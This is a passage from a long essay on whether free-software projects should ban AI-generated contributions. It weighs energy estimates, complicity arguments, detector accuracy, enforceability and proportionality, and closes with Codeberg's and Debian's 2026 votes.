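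| Estimate | Session | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | His median session, 24 model calls | 41 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, ignoring re-reading | Average of 42 sessions | about 240 Wh |
| The Climate Brink | Hausfather's median session, over 100 model calls | 600 Wh (250–1,200) |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, charging for re-reading | Average of the same 42 sessions | about 6,000 Wh |

Couch's session was much shorter than Hausfather's, which explains a lot of the gap between them. The other two rows cover the same sessions, so the gap between them comes from the estimators. Couch assumes 39 Wh per million re-read tokens, 390 per million new ones and 1,950 per million generated ones. At those rates, the engineer's 42 sessions would use about 63 kWh, or 1,500 Wh a session, which is between the two estimates. Nobody has checked either estimator against a meter for conversations this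 long. In *TokWatt*, a database of such estimates, Bahi (2026) uses 321 Wh for a session, the midpoint of Couch's and Hausfather's figures, and counts it among his least certain values.

The engineer often kept one conversation going through many tasks. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting a new conversation for each task would have cut their higher estimate by about 60%.

At 600 Wh, a session uses about 2% of the electricity that an average American household uses in a day, based on the household figure in Ostrovsky (2026), *What you need to know about AI energy use*. An unusually large job uses far more. Over 15 days, Claude and 166 subagents did most of the work on *WFDB-x* (2026), a software package in seven programming languages, and read 4.73 billion tokens. If nearly all of that was re-reading, it used about 184 kWh at Couch's rate, or roughly six days of a household's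 electricity.

According to Ostrovsky, AI as a whole uses a few percent of US electricity, and all data centres together produce less than 1% of the world's CO2 emissions. But he reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. Some of the harm is local. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4.

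### Codeberg's two votes

Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts open source projects, has turned complaints like these into rules. Its members voted on two motions, with voting closing on 22 July 2026. In one, they promised not to train LLMs on users' code or data, and declared such technologies "incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free & open source software". In the other, they decided by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, to change the terms so that a hosted project may not "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI, as Sneddon (2026) reports in *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*. About half of the active members voted.

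Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, explain the reasons on Codeberg's behalf. Crawlers fetch every page of every project, which slows the site and takes up administrators' time. A type of drive that Codeberg once bought for €700 now costs €3,700. Some projects with one developer and almost no users use as much storage and automated testing as the largest communities on the site. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues also object to the amount of power and water that data centres use. They fear that people will each generate throwaway programs instead of improving software together.

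Many of these are burdens on Codeberg itself, and a host doesn't need a theory of complicity to refuse them. The exceptions also suggest that complicity isn't the basis of Codeberg's objection. Codeberg expects to tolerate small generated experiments that use few resources. It also doesn't object to maintainers who knowingly accept some generated contributions, as long as their project doesn't otherwise use LLMs heavily. If using a model were wrong because of what its maker had done, a small generated script would be objectionable too.

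The programmer Armin Ronacher accepts that Codeberg may run its platform as it likes, but points out that a majority vote doesn't make a decision good. He also says he couldn't assign percentages of authorship to his recent work, which makes "mostly" an awkward test.

SourceHut (2026), another host, relied more openly on the complicity argument when it changed its terms in August. It prohibits original content written with LLMs, as well as software that helps people use them. Its staff mention the same practical problems as Codeberg but write that their rationale "is more about politics and ethics than anything else", with the climate as the biggest concern.

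### From a harm to a duty

Philosophers usually take "complicity" to mean more than being connected to a wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat people as complicit when they knowingly contribute to another person's wrongdoing. A volunteer who asks a model for a bug fix in December can't have contributed to a crawl for training data that ended in the spring. She does cause her session to use electricity, but that doesn't require anyone else to do wrong. It makes sense to judge it like any other use of electricity, by how much she used and what she got for it.

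Geiger's argument in proposal A is about benefiting from past harm. He concedes that a single session doesn't use massive resources or overload anyone's website, but objects that "the fact that they can be used at all is a direct result" of the companies' conduct. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice they benefit from, even if they had no part in it. On that view, a project that uses LLMs might owe help to the administrators whose sites the scrapers overload, for example by contributing to Anubis or hosting a mirror.

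It isn't clear that the project must also give up the benefit. Someone can drive on a road built by forced labourers and still think the government owes the labourers' families money. Refusing an AI-generated patch doesn't help an administrator whose site has already been harmed, just as staying off the road doesn't help the families.

A contributor who pays for a model also adds to demand, and her money can help fund the next crawl or data centre. This is the strongest argument for calling her complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense, because her contribution comes before the harm. How much a project's ban reduces demand depends on the contributor. If she pays only to work on the project, she may cancel her subscription. If her employer pays for the model and she uses it all day at work, the AI company loses almost nothing when one project refuses her patches. Free users pay nothing, but they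 add to the user numbers a company shows its investors.

Demand also affects some harms more than others. A data centre uses more electricity as people use the models more. Scraping depends much less on any one customer, since a company that wants the kernel's history will probably crawl it with or without that customer.

A project can also refuse generated code out of solidarity, one of the two ethical motives that the Creative Commons team names. In *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Hill argues that a person can have good reason to dissociate herself from a wrong even if her protest won't stop it. This reason doesn't depend on how much money or electricity goes into using a model. It is a good reason for people who share the objection, but it is harder to impose on contributors who don't. The people whom a project wants to support may not want a ban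 either. For example, scrapers burden the kernel's servers every day, but the kernel's developers accept generated code.

### Whether a tiny effect is an excuse

The most common reply to the demand argument is that one project makes almost no difference. Suppose a project accepts 1,000 generated patches a year, each made with five prompts to a coding agent. At Hausfather's central estimate of 150 Wh per prompt, generating the patches uses 750 kWh. With average American electricity, that emits about 260 kg of CO2, roughly a third of one passenger's share of the emissions from a return flight between San Francisco and New York.

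Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known answer to this kind of reply. He imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for any of them to notice. Together the torturers cause agony, and they all act wrongly. So a project can't excuse itself just by showing that nobody will notice its emissions. But unlike the torturers, the project gets something worthwhile, namely 1,000 patches.

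Shelly Kagan gives a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He describes a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time 25 are sold. A customer who buys one usually changes nothing, but she has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so on average she causes the production of one chicken. Similarly, a small increase in model use might occasionally lead a company to build more capacity. Mark Budolfson replies that real supply chains have so much slack that a customer's chance of triggering an order may be far lower. His reply seems right about decisions to crawl or build, but it matters less for the electricity a session draws while it runs. Kagan is right that the expected effect of that electricity use isn't zero, though in this example it is only 260 kg.

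Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people share responsibility for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make individually. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, which would have gone much the same way if any one airman had not taken part. His argument applies more clearly to engineers who build a scraper than to a volunteer who uses a model trained on the scraped data. The airmen were all trying to bomb the city, whereas the volunteer is trying to fix a driver and may want the scraping to stop.

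SourceHut's staff doubt that taking shorter showers compares with institutional change, but they answer that individuals "make a difference when they have their hands on the levers of those institutions". That is a reasonable argument for a host, which sets terms for many projects. It is weaker if it relies on AI companies losing users. Debian has 1,045 developers and ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so if every Debian developer stopped using it, OpenAI would lose about one user in a million. A ban by Debian would have to work by persuading other institutions to follow its example.

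### Whether other harms matter

Critics of bans ask why generated code should get special treatment when projects already depend on things that do comparable harm. Developers buy laptops, rent servers and fly to conferences. Servo keeps its code on GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, sells Copilot.

In proposal H, Levsen anticipated the objection that other activities also damage the climate. "How is this even an argument?" he asked. If other people won't stop, he thought, that is "even more reason to compensate for their irresponsible actions". He is right that a bigger harm doesn't excuse a smaller one.

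People also make the comparison to set priorities, not only as an excuse. Masley argues in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* that the climate movement should focus its limited time and energy on the biggest problems, such as fossil fuel power plants, driving and the meat industry. He was writing about chatbots, which use far less electricity than coding agents, and he expects future AI to be a problem. Still, Levsen wants to stop climate change as much and as fast as possible, so he has reason to care about which harms are largest.

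A project that rejects LLMs over 260 kg of CO2 should, to be consistent, also object to one developer's long flight to a conference. The project might reasonably answer that the conference is worth the emissions because people meet and solve problems there. But it is then weighing benefits against emissions, and contributors who use LLMs can fairly ask it to weigh the benefits of LLMs too. SourceHut's staff acknowledge some benefits, including real security bugs that LLMs have found.

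SourceHut's staff also say they wouldn't base a policy on their views about Palestine, because they know too little about it and the policy would achieve nothing. They feel obliged to judge what LLMs do to software because software is their profession. This explains why a software host would act on AI before meat. But this reasoning supports their objections about licences and crawlers better than their main objection, which is about the climate, where they have no special expertise.

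### Models that run on a contributor's own machine

A contributor can download an open model and run it at home. She then pays nothing to the company that trained it, so she hardly strengthens demand. She still benefits from whatever crawling went into the training data, and she still uses electricity.

Running a model at home usually takes more energy per token than running it in a data centre, as Adolf (2026) explains in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*. But models that fit on a home computer are small, so they can use less energy per task. In an experiment for *AgentStop* (2026), an agent running a 30-billion-weight model on consumer hardware used about 3 Wh on each coding task it failed. It solved only 18.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug fixes, so it failed 4.3 tasks for every one it solved, wasting about 13 Wh. Even with this waste,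 it used far less energy per solved task than Hausfather's 150 Wh per prompt, though he may well have asked for more work in each prompt.

Apertus avoids still more of the objections. Its makers honoured websites' opt-outs, as *Apertus* (2025) describes, and trained it using hydroelectric power. No AI company profits when someone runs it at home. Objectors can still cite the argument by SourceHut's staff that when AI uses clean electricity, other industries have to wait longer for theirs.

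The first problem Jackson lists in proposal C is that LLMs undermine the way free software communities form, which could happen no matter who trained the model or what powered it. A maintainer who would refuse a patch written with Apertus on a solar-powered computer needs an argument like Jackson's, because very little of the case against the companies applies to that patch.

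## Whether a ban can be enforced

A patch written with the language model Apertus on a solar-powered computer looks like any other patch. A maintainer who would refuse it may never find out that a model was used unless the contributor says so. Critics therefore often call bans unenforceable, which can mean that maintainers can't detect violations, that they can't prove them without accusing innocent people, or that contributors will ignore the rule.

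Contributors can comply with a ban on AI-generated code even when maintainers can't detect violations. Similarly, a teacher who forbids books on a take-home exam can't see who opens one, but most students may still follow the rule.

### What detectors catch

For a while, maintainers could recognise generated patches by their poor quality. Bonzini wrote in his May 2026 proposal that QEMU's ban was easy to maintain "while LLM output was rarely usable on its own". Maintainers need other evidence to recognise good generated code, and researchers have built programs that look for it in the text of a file.

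One of the more careful attempts is by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*. They trained two versions of a small code model, one on human-written files and one on generated files. For each token, their detector calculates:

log P_generated(token | preceding tokens) − log P_human(token | preceding tokens)

The simplest version averages this difference over the file, and a high average suggests that an LLM wrote it. The subtraction is needed because a line like "return total;" is predictable whoever writes it. More elaborate versions also score short blocks of lines to find generated passages in a file written mostly by a person.

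They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written test files, then ran it on 11,773 files that models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had written or changed. One of the two best versions gave these results:

| What the model had done | Files caught |
|---|---|
| Written a whole file from a description | 74.0% |
| The same, using models the detector hadn't trained on | 82.6% |
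| Rewritten a person's file | 65.9% |
| Reorganised code within a person's file | 30.9% |
| Completed a file that a person had started | 25.5% |
| Filled gaps in a person's file | 11.2% |

The average catch rate is 48.4%, but contributors to an established project mostly change existing files, so the lower rows are more relevant. When a model had written less than a fifth of a file, this version caught about 11%. When the simplest version ignored comments, its average catch rate fell from 47.1% to 21.4%, so a contributor who writes her own comments may be much harder to catch. Xu, Liu and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on what a detector would achieve in practice. On another group's collection of jointly written files, none of their versions caught more than 19.1%.

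Light editing also makes AI-generated code harder to detect. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that existing detectors performed poorly on code with renamed variables or adjusted structure, though training on altered examples helped. According to *Droid* (2025), specialised detectors can work against "honest actors" but are vulnerable to code altered to look human-written. This limits their use in enforcing a ban, since projects need detectors mainly for contributors who conceal their use of AI.

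A maintainer could also ask a chatbot whether code was AI-generated. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested eight general-purpose LLMs and three dedicated detectors on a small sample of 18 human-written programs and 126 generated ones. Two of the dedicated detectors labelled almost everything as generated, including the human-written programs. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the code, while Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 33% to 71%. Djire concludes that detectors go out of date as models change. That can't fully explain the results, because one of the two failed detectors was designed to recognise ChatGPT's code, and ChatGPT had written some of the programs.

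### What a flag is worth

Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches, of which 100 are AI-generated, and uses a detector that catches 90% of the generated patches and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The detector flags 90 generated patches and 45 human-written ones, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong.

In general, if b is the share of patches that are generated, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human-written patches that it wrongly flags, the innocent share of the flags is:

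f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb)

The second and third rows below use rates close to those in *From Tokens to Files*, treating each patch as one file.

| Generated, out of 1,000 | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 100 | 48% | 1% | 48 | 9 | 16% |
| 100 | 11% | 1% | 11 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |

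The last row describes a project whose ban mostly works. The better contributors obey the rule, the less a flag means.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also ran their detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, when almost nobody was using LLMs to write code. Depending on the version, the detector wrongly flagged only 0.55% to 0.81% of them. But one version flagged 2.2% of the C files and 4.3% of those in Dart, a less common language. A false alarm is also more likely when a patch changes many files. If each of ten files has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the chance that at least one will be is 9.6%. When the detector classified individual lines instead of files, it flagged 17% of the human-written lines. Xu, Liu and colleagues warn that highlighting flagged lines for a reviewer could present "unreliable evidence as if it were localized proof".

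### From suspicion to sanctions

A project can reject a patch without proving that AI was used, because nobody has a right to have a patch accepted. Under the ban Berrangé wrote for QEMU, the project would decline any contribution if the use of AI was "known or suspected". A contributor whom QEMU wrongly suspected would lose only her patch and some hours of work.

Sanctions against people can do more damage. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions in the policies they studied, including 91 threats to close pull requests and 39 threats to ban or block users. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, keep a public list of people who have submitted bad generated code and invite other projects to use it. Someone listed by mistake could therefore lose access to several projects. However, these measures mostly target bad work, which a maintainer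 can identify by pointing to faults in the patch. A total ban also covers good patches, and to enforce it against those, the maintainer has to show where they came from.

Questioning a contributor doesn't reveal whether a model drafted her code, because someone who understands the code can explain it either way. Maintainers of the testing tool Vitest have an easier problem, since they only want to exclude contributions with no human involvement. They label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds, so a contributor flagged by mistake only needs to reply.

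In *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy*, NYKevin (2024) argued that if a project bans AI contributions without saying which uses it means, people will disagree loudly and accuse each other of cheating. For example, one contributor might have ChatGPT correct her grammar, while another has Copilot write a whole function. Gentoo's ban on content created "with the assistance of" AI tools is open to this objection.

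There seem to be few well-documented cases of a project catching someone who broke a ban by hiding an LLM's help. That could mean that people obey bans or that nobody notices when they don't. Hora and colleagues' count of penalties doesn't help to decide which, because it covers the penalties projects threaten, not those they have imposed.

In 2025, before the Linux kernel had any rule on LLMs, the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about using them for kernel work. Corbet (2025) reported on the talk in *Supporting kernel development with large language models*, and readers asked why a patch Levin had generated, which they knew about because he had mentioned it, carried no disclosure. In *No disclosure for LLM-generated patch?*, one reader, excors (2025), pointed out that reviewers look for the mistakes people make in good faith, so it helps them to know when an LLM wrote the code.

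Some projects have rules that don't require detecting AI-generated code. The browser project Ladybird accepts pull requests only from its maintainers, and tldraw and Flue reportedly close outsiders' pull requests automatically. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) cautions that AI may not be the only reason for Ladybird's policy. PocketBase, a database project, blames "recent LLM spam" for a similar restriction, which it calls temporary. Such rules are easy to enforce, but they also exclude outsiders who write code by hand, and they don't stop maintainers from using an LLM.

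### How much use goes undisclosed

Projects that only ask for disclosure don't seem to get much of it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers eight mainstream scientific software projects whose pull request forms ask about AI. In the median project, only 4.56% of pull requests in 2026 disclosed AI use. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to estimate that the most experienced developers on GitHub used generative AI in 28% of their code, and newcomers in 41%. The difference suggests that many contributors don't disclose their AI use even when a project asks, but it doesn't measure dishonesty, because the two papers studied different people and classifiers make mistakes.

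Commit records don't reliably show whether a developer used AI. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for agents' own accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags in authors' names and configuration files. They found GitHub Copilot's configuration file in 92,276 projects, but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. Searching for Claude Code's account alone found 28,154 commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 they found by combining methods. Developers can also switch an agent's signature off, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes. A project that searches for signatures will catch people who haven't read its policy, but anyone who wants to hide their use of AI can remove the signature.

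*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) estimates LLM use with detectors. The share of code that the detectors judged likely to be AI-generated fell over time. Since LLM use was growing, the detectors were probably missing more of the newer models' output, a possibility the study raises.

None of this shows how many people break a ban, because the figures come mostly from projects that allow LLMs or have no rule about them. An anonymous survey of contributors to Gentoo or Servo could give a first estimate.

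### Whether a ban teaches people to hide

The Electronic Frontier Foundation decided against a ban for its open source projects. It reasoned that LLM use had become so widespread that a blanket ban would be "impractical to enforce". It instead asks contributors to disclose their use of LLMs, and requires them to understand the code they submit and to write comments and documentation themselves.

Proposal D in Debian's August vote went further, calling a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable". The argument for "counter-productive" is that a ban gives contributors a reason to hide their use of LLMs. Suppose a contributor has a good fix that an LLM wrote. Under a ban, the project will refuse the fix if she admits this, but will probably accept it if she keeps quiet. The ban therefore penalizes honest people the most, and the project ends up with unlabelled generated code.

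Disapproval can lead developers to hide their use of AI even without a ban. In early 2026 a user of the game manager Lutris noticed LLM-generated commits and asked its developer whether the project was "slop now". The developer defended his use of Claude but said he had expected the complaint and had already removed Claude's name from the commits. "Good luck figuring out what's generated and what is not," he wrote. After more criticism he restored the credit, according to GamingOnLinux's *Lutris now being built with Claude AI* (2026).

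EFF's alternative also depends on honesty, because maintainers can't identify AI-written comments any more easily than AI-written code. But contributors have less to lose by telling the truth than they would under a ban. The Deno project, for example, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI tools, but rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use.

Whether a ban increases the amount of hidden generated code depends on how many people would otherwise have disclosed it. Suppose that without a ban, 100 of a project's patches would be generated, and contributors would disclose 60 and hide 40. If a ban led contributors to write 75 of those patches by hand or not send them, and they hid the other 25, hidden use would fall from 40 patches to 25. It would rise only if they hid more than 40. If disclosure rates are as low as those in scientific software, a ban may not prevent many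 disclosures. The objection is stronger as a point about fairness, because a ban most disadvantages contributors who would have been honest about their use.

### A promise that nobody can check

When Matthias Geiger wrote proposal A, the ban that Debian's developers rejected, he conceded that enforcement could be a challenge. He called the ban "a statement of intent by the Debian community" and trusted the community to follow it in good faith. Holger Levsen's proposal H acknowledged that LLM use can be "hard if not impossible to detect", and partly for that reason he offered only a position statement.

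Geiger's reply is plausible for Debian, whose members must show their skills before they can upload packages and often work together for years. It is less plausible for a popular GitHub project that gets patches from strangers. Simon Richter (2026), another Debian developer, noted that even Debian had few ways to respond to bad uploads, "all of them heavy-handed". He wrote that "you can't stop me anyway!" is not a policy, and didn't think the lack of better options excused anyone from making rules.

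Defenders of bans can also argue that a rule can be useful even when nobody can verify compliance. Projects have relied on Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) sign-offs for two decades, though maintainers can't check whether they are true. Signing off reminds contributors what they are promising, and most people don't like to sign a false statement.

This is a good answer to the claim that an unverifiable rule can't work, but a ban on LLMs is probably harder to enforce than a ban on stolen code. Few programmers are regularly tempted to paste in code they have no right to use, whereas an LLM may be built into the editor they use all day. Most programmers also agree that stealing code is wrong, while many see nothing wrong with using an LLM. And a false sign-off can be exposed years later if the real author recognises her code, but nobody could recognise hidden LLM use in this way unless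 the model had copied existing code.

### Where the blame falls

A ban also makes it clear who is at fault if generated code gets in, because a contributor who submits such code despite the ban has deceived the project.

A ban protects a project from copyright claims less than maintainers might hope. Infringement doesn't depend on whether the project knew about the copying, as the *Altai* case showed. If an undisclosed AI-generated patch contains someone else's copyrighted function, the ban doesn't give the project permission to distribute it. The project might have a claim against the contributor who lied, but a volunteer probably couldn't pay much. A ban reduces the legal risk mainly by reducing the number of generated patches, so its value depends on compliance. If nine contributors in ten obey and the rest carry on as before, about a tenth of the risk remains.

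Whether hidden violations defeat a ban adopted for ethical reasons depends on the ban's aim. A project that wants to avoid complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense can succeed even if some contributors cheat, because complicity requires a knowing contribution and the project has been deceived. The same applies to a project that wants to show solidarity with authors or administrators, unless so many people ignore the ban that its maintainers are only pretending not to know. If the aim is to reduce electricity use or deny AI companies money, every violation makes the ban less effective, because a hidden coding session uses as much electricity as a disclosed one and the subscription costs the same.

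### Code from upstream

A ban is also harder for a distribution to enforce because most of the code it ships comes from other projects. Simon Richter wrote that Debian could influence those projects only by setting a good example or by the "nuclear option" of not packaging their software and explaining why. Proposal A therefore exempted upstream projects, along with their patches and security fixes, as Gentoo's ban does.

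The exemption for upstream code creates a way around the ban. If a Debian developer also maintains the upstream program, she could openly use an LLM to fix a bug there and then package the new version. Debian would have refused the same code if she had submitted it as a Debian patch. Debian often can't tell how much generated code it receives this way, because about half of the AI policies that Hora and colleagues studied don't require contributors to disclose it.

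If upstream code infringes somebody's copyright, a distribution that ships it may infringe too, regardless of the rules it sets for its own developers. A ban on direct contributions therefore covers only a small part of a distribution's legal risk. According to the *Detailed Summary of the Debian AI-Generated Content Discussion (May 2024)*, Russ Allbery suggested that Debian deal with problems as they appear and treat a package that violates its guidelines because of AI content like any other bug. That approach works for upstream code as well as Debian's own, and it requires evidence about a particular package rather than a guess about who used an LLM.

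Upstream bans can also bind a distribution's developers. Ian Jackson's proposal C would have required Debian's contributors to respect upstream bans, with disciplinary action for violations. A packager who used an LLM to fix a bug in Servo could not have sent the fix to Servo's maintainers. But the maintainers would have had to rely on her to say how she wrote it.

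## Whether a total ban is proportionate

Even if everybody obeyed a ban, it could still be a bad rule, because it might refuse much more than the project has reason to refuse. European courts have a similar worry about laws that restrict people's rights, and ask whether the restriction is proportionate. For a ban on generated code, the test comes down to three questions:

1. Does the ban serve its aim?
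2. Would a milder rule serve the aim as well?
3. Are the costs of the ban worth bearing?

The questions are useful for a project even though it isn't a government, because the project itself bears much of the harm if its ban is too broad. The answers depend on the ban's aim. One person may support a ban to keep other people's code out of the project and another to protest against AI companies, but a limit on large patches might satisfy only the first.

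### If the aim is to avoid copyright claims

A ban reduces the risk of copyright claims roughly in proportion to how many contributors obey it, though only for code that people contribute directly. It is harder to show that a milder rule would not be enough, because some generated patches are much more likely to infringe copyright than others, and a project can remove most of the risk by refusing only the riskiest ones.

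Suppose contributors would send a project 1,000 generated patches a year. Of these, 800 add one function each, such as a short test, and 200 add 20 functions each. If each function has a 0.05% chance of infringing, as in the earlier examples, the expected number of infringing patches is:

- Small patches: 800 × 0.0005 = 0.4
- Large patches: 200 × (1 − 0.9995^20) ≈ 2.0

Refusing only the large patches prevents about 83% of the infringements and keeps 80% of the patches. Refusing the small ones too prevents another 0.4 infringements a year, but the project loses 800 patches. If an LLM saves an hour on each, the ban takes up 800 more hours of volunteers' time. Even if every infringement led to a 200-hour dispute, disputes over the small patches would take only about 80 hours. The risk would have to be ten times higher for the total ban to save as much time as it loses.

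QEMU and GCC now accept small generated changes and refuse large or legally significant ones. Debian's developers considered something similar in February 2026, when Lucas Nussbaum drafted a proposal to allow AI-assisted contributions. Sean Whitton suggested that it distinguish between using AI to search code, review it, generate prototypes, do search-and-replace refactoring and generate production code. Nussbaum didn't see the use of such distinctions as long as people were using the tools to generate code, because he thought the core issue was that the output ended up in Debian. His argument is a reason not to restrict searching and reviewing, which put no generated text into Debian, but it overlooks the difference between a mechanical refactoring, which has little room for copied expression, and a new component, which has a lot.

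Disclosure reduces copyright risk less than a size limit does. It helps a project find suspect patches later but doesn't keep them out, so it works best alongside a limit. It also works only if contributors are honest.

A maintainer could defend a total ban on the grounds that a milder rule takes more work. Somebody has to decide whether a patch is mechanical or whether it exceeds the limit, and a project with one overworked maintainer may reasonably prefer a rule that can be stated in one sentence. The argument that only a ban achieves the lowest possible risk is weaker, because a project with that aim should also refuse handwritten patches from strangers.

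### If the aim is ethical

One participant in Debian's February discussion thought that people who complain about AI object to what creating the technology does to free software, society and the environment, not to the assistance of a tool as such. If so, a size limit doesn't address their objection, because a ten-line test comes from the same model, and the same company, as a ten-thousand-line component. Disclosure doesn't make the patch acceptable either, but it lets people who object avoid working on generated code. Tobias Frost's proposal in Debian's August vote encouraged disclosure for this reason.

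How well a ban serves an ethical aim depends on the objector's goal. A ban by one project does little to cut emissions or AI companies' income, because the project's share of either is tiny. It works better as a public statement. Vernon wanted Debian to "take a clear stand against the use of genAI" and to encourage other free software projects to do the same. A ban makes that stand convincing because the project gives something up. If Debian condemned the tools but kept accepting code made with them, some people would doubt its sincerity.

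A position statement would be a milder alternative to a ban. It would reach the same readers without forcing developers who disagree to act on it. That seems enough for someone who mainly wants to persuade, but not for someone who thinks accepting the code makes Debian complicit.

A project could also refuse only models whose makers have behaved badly. After the August vote, a Debian developer quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides* suggested that the next discussion should distinguish LLMs that run locally from those in the cloud, because users might have more control over what data local models were trained on. A rule based on how a company made its model would match the ethical objection more closely than a total ban, which also excludes models whose makers did nothing wrong.

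However, such a rule would do little about copyright, since a model from a scrupulous maker can still reproduce a GPL function. A project that takes both objections seriously would need one rule about models and another about patches, and maintainers can't easily check compliance with either. The best argument for a total ban may be that it is much simpler than this combination.

### Lost help

The most obvious drawback of a ban is that the project loses useful contributions. A contributor with a good generated fix may not bother to rewrite it by hand. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that in early 2026 developers were using coding agents in nearly 30% of projects on GitHub and in 76% of new ones, so a ban rules out the way many potential newcomers work. *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* (2026), an article on the Linux news site It's FOSS, goes further and guesses, not absurdly,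 that projects will have to compromise because so few contributors will be able to code without AI.

A project loses less from a ban than the number of refused patches suggests, because reviewing those patches would also have taken time. Yang and colleagues quote a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, who wrote that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions an analysis of more than 300 repositories by the firm OX Security, which found that generated code was no worse than human code line for line, and that the problem was its volume. This supports limiting the number of patches, as some projects do, more than it supports refusing good ones.

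Matthias Geiger, who proposed a ban, also argued that newcomers who depend on an LLM never learn how Debian's packaging works, and so can't replace a developer who burns out. If he is right, Debian would lose patches now under a ban, but few future maintainers. Nobody seems to have measured this, and doing so would take years.

### Translation and accessibility

A contributor who writes poor English may use an LLM to translate a bug report, and one who can't type for long may use it to turn dictated instructions into code. A ban can make it harder for both of them to take part, and could stop them from contributing at all. Nobody seems to have counted how many contributors rely on LLMs in these ways, so it's hard to say how much this would affect a typical project.

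According to Debian, Geiger's ban, one of the options on its ballot, covered translations of documentation and Debian's official communication. Ian Jackson's proposal C required people to draft all messages to other people without an LLM, including bug reports, mailing list posts and blog posts on Debian's shared feed. Moderators could make "narrow and tailored exceptions", so a disabled contributor who relied on an LLM to write might have had to explain her disability to a moderator before she could report a bug. GCC's policy avoids this by allowing translation and text-to-speech tools outright.

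If a ban is meant to avoid copyright claims, extending it to AI-translated bug reports achieves almost nothing, because nobody will ship the reports as part of a program. A translated manual is different, since the project distributes it. If the ban's aim is ethical, exempting translated bug reports weakens it a little, but an objector can consistently think that a contributor's need for help outweighs the small amount of electricity used. A ban without this exemption is therefore hard to defend on either ground.

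### Conflict among volunteers

When Nussbaum posted his draft in February, Harlan Lieberman-Berg urged him not to hold a vote yet, because it would be "extremely divisive -- even schismatic". AI-generated code had already caused trouble in other projects. Yang and colleagues report that more than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban after a member of the committee that runs Node.js submitted a 19,000-line change generated with Claude Code. In the GHC compiler's discussion, one participant who could support only a blanket ban conceded that it might be bad for the project, and said they would stop engaging.

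A permissive rule causes conflict too. Antoine Le Gonidec, a Debian developer, had seconded four of the five August options that would have banned or discouraged LLMs. After they lost, he wrote that he was "no longer willing to be seen as a part of Debian" and compared its neutral position to collaborating with fascism. Debian (2026) recorded him as an emeritus developer on 29 August, the day after voting closed. The winning option's author said he regretted losing contributors, but that some would have left whichever side won.

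Critics therefore can't count all the conflict over LLMs as harm caused by bans. The relevant number is how many more people would leave a project with a ban than without one, and maintainers don't know that number in advance.

### Debian's eight options

Debian's vote is the best-documented case of a large project weighing a ban against milder rules. From 15 to 28 August 2026, 425 of its 1,045 developers (about 41%) voted (Debian, 2026). The table lists the options roughly from strictest to most permissive, with the number of voters who preferred each option and then the number who preferred the alternative.

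| Option | What it would do | Against "none of the above" | Against the winner, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ban LLM contributions | Forbid contributions written with an LLM's assistance | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| G: Debian is created by humans | Forbid LLM output, but allow LLMs for research and analysis | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| C: Reject LLMs as far as practical | Ask people to avoid LLMs, require disclosure, forbid LLM-drafted messages | 176–230 | 127–272 |
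| H: Climate destruction is a deal breaker | Condemn and discourage LLM use, without a binding rule | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| F: A cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid LLMs where practical | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| B: Allow with conditions | Allow LLMs, but ask for disclosure and licence checks | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| D: Accept for Debian work | Accept LLM-assisted work if contributors understand it and label it | 259–146 | 115–232 |
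| E: Responsible use | Neither endorse nor prohibit LLMs, and leave disclosure voluntary | 281–126 | – |

The order follows *Debian General Resolution* (2026), a comparison written for voters. Its makers warn that they generated it with AI assistance and that it may contain mistakes. Another order would also make sense, because B and D accept generated code more explicitly than E does but set more requirements for the people who contribute it. E is neutral in tone and the most permissive in practice.

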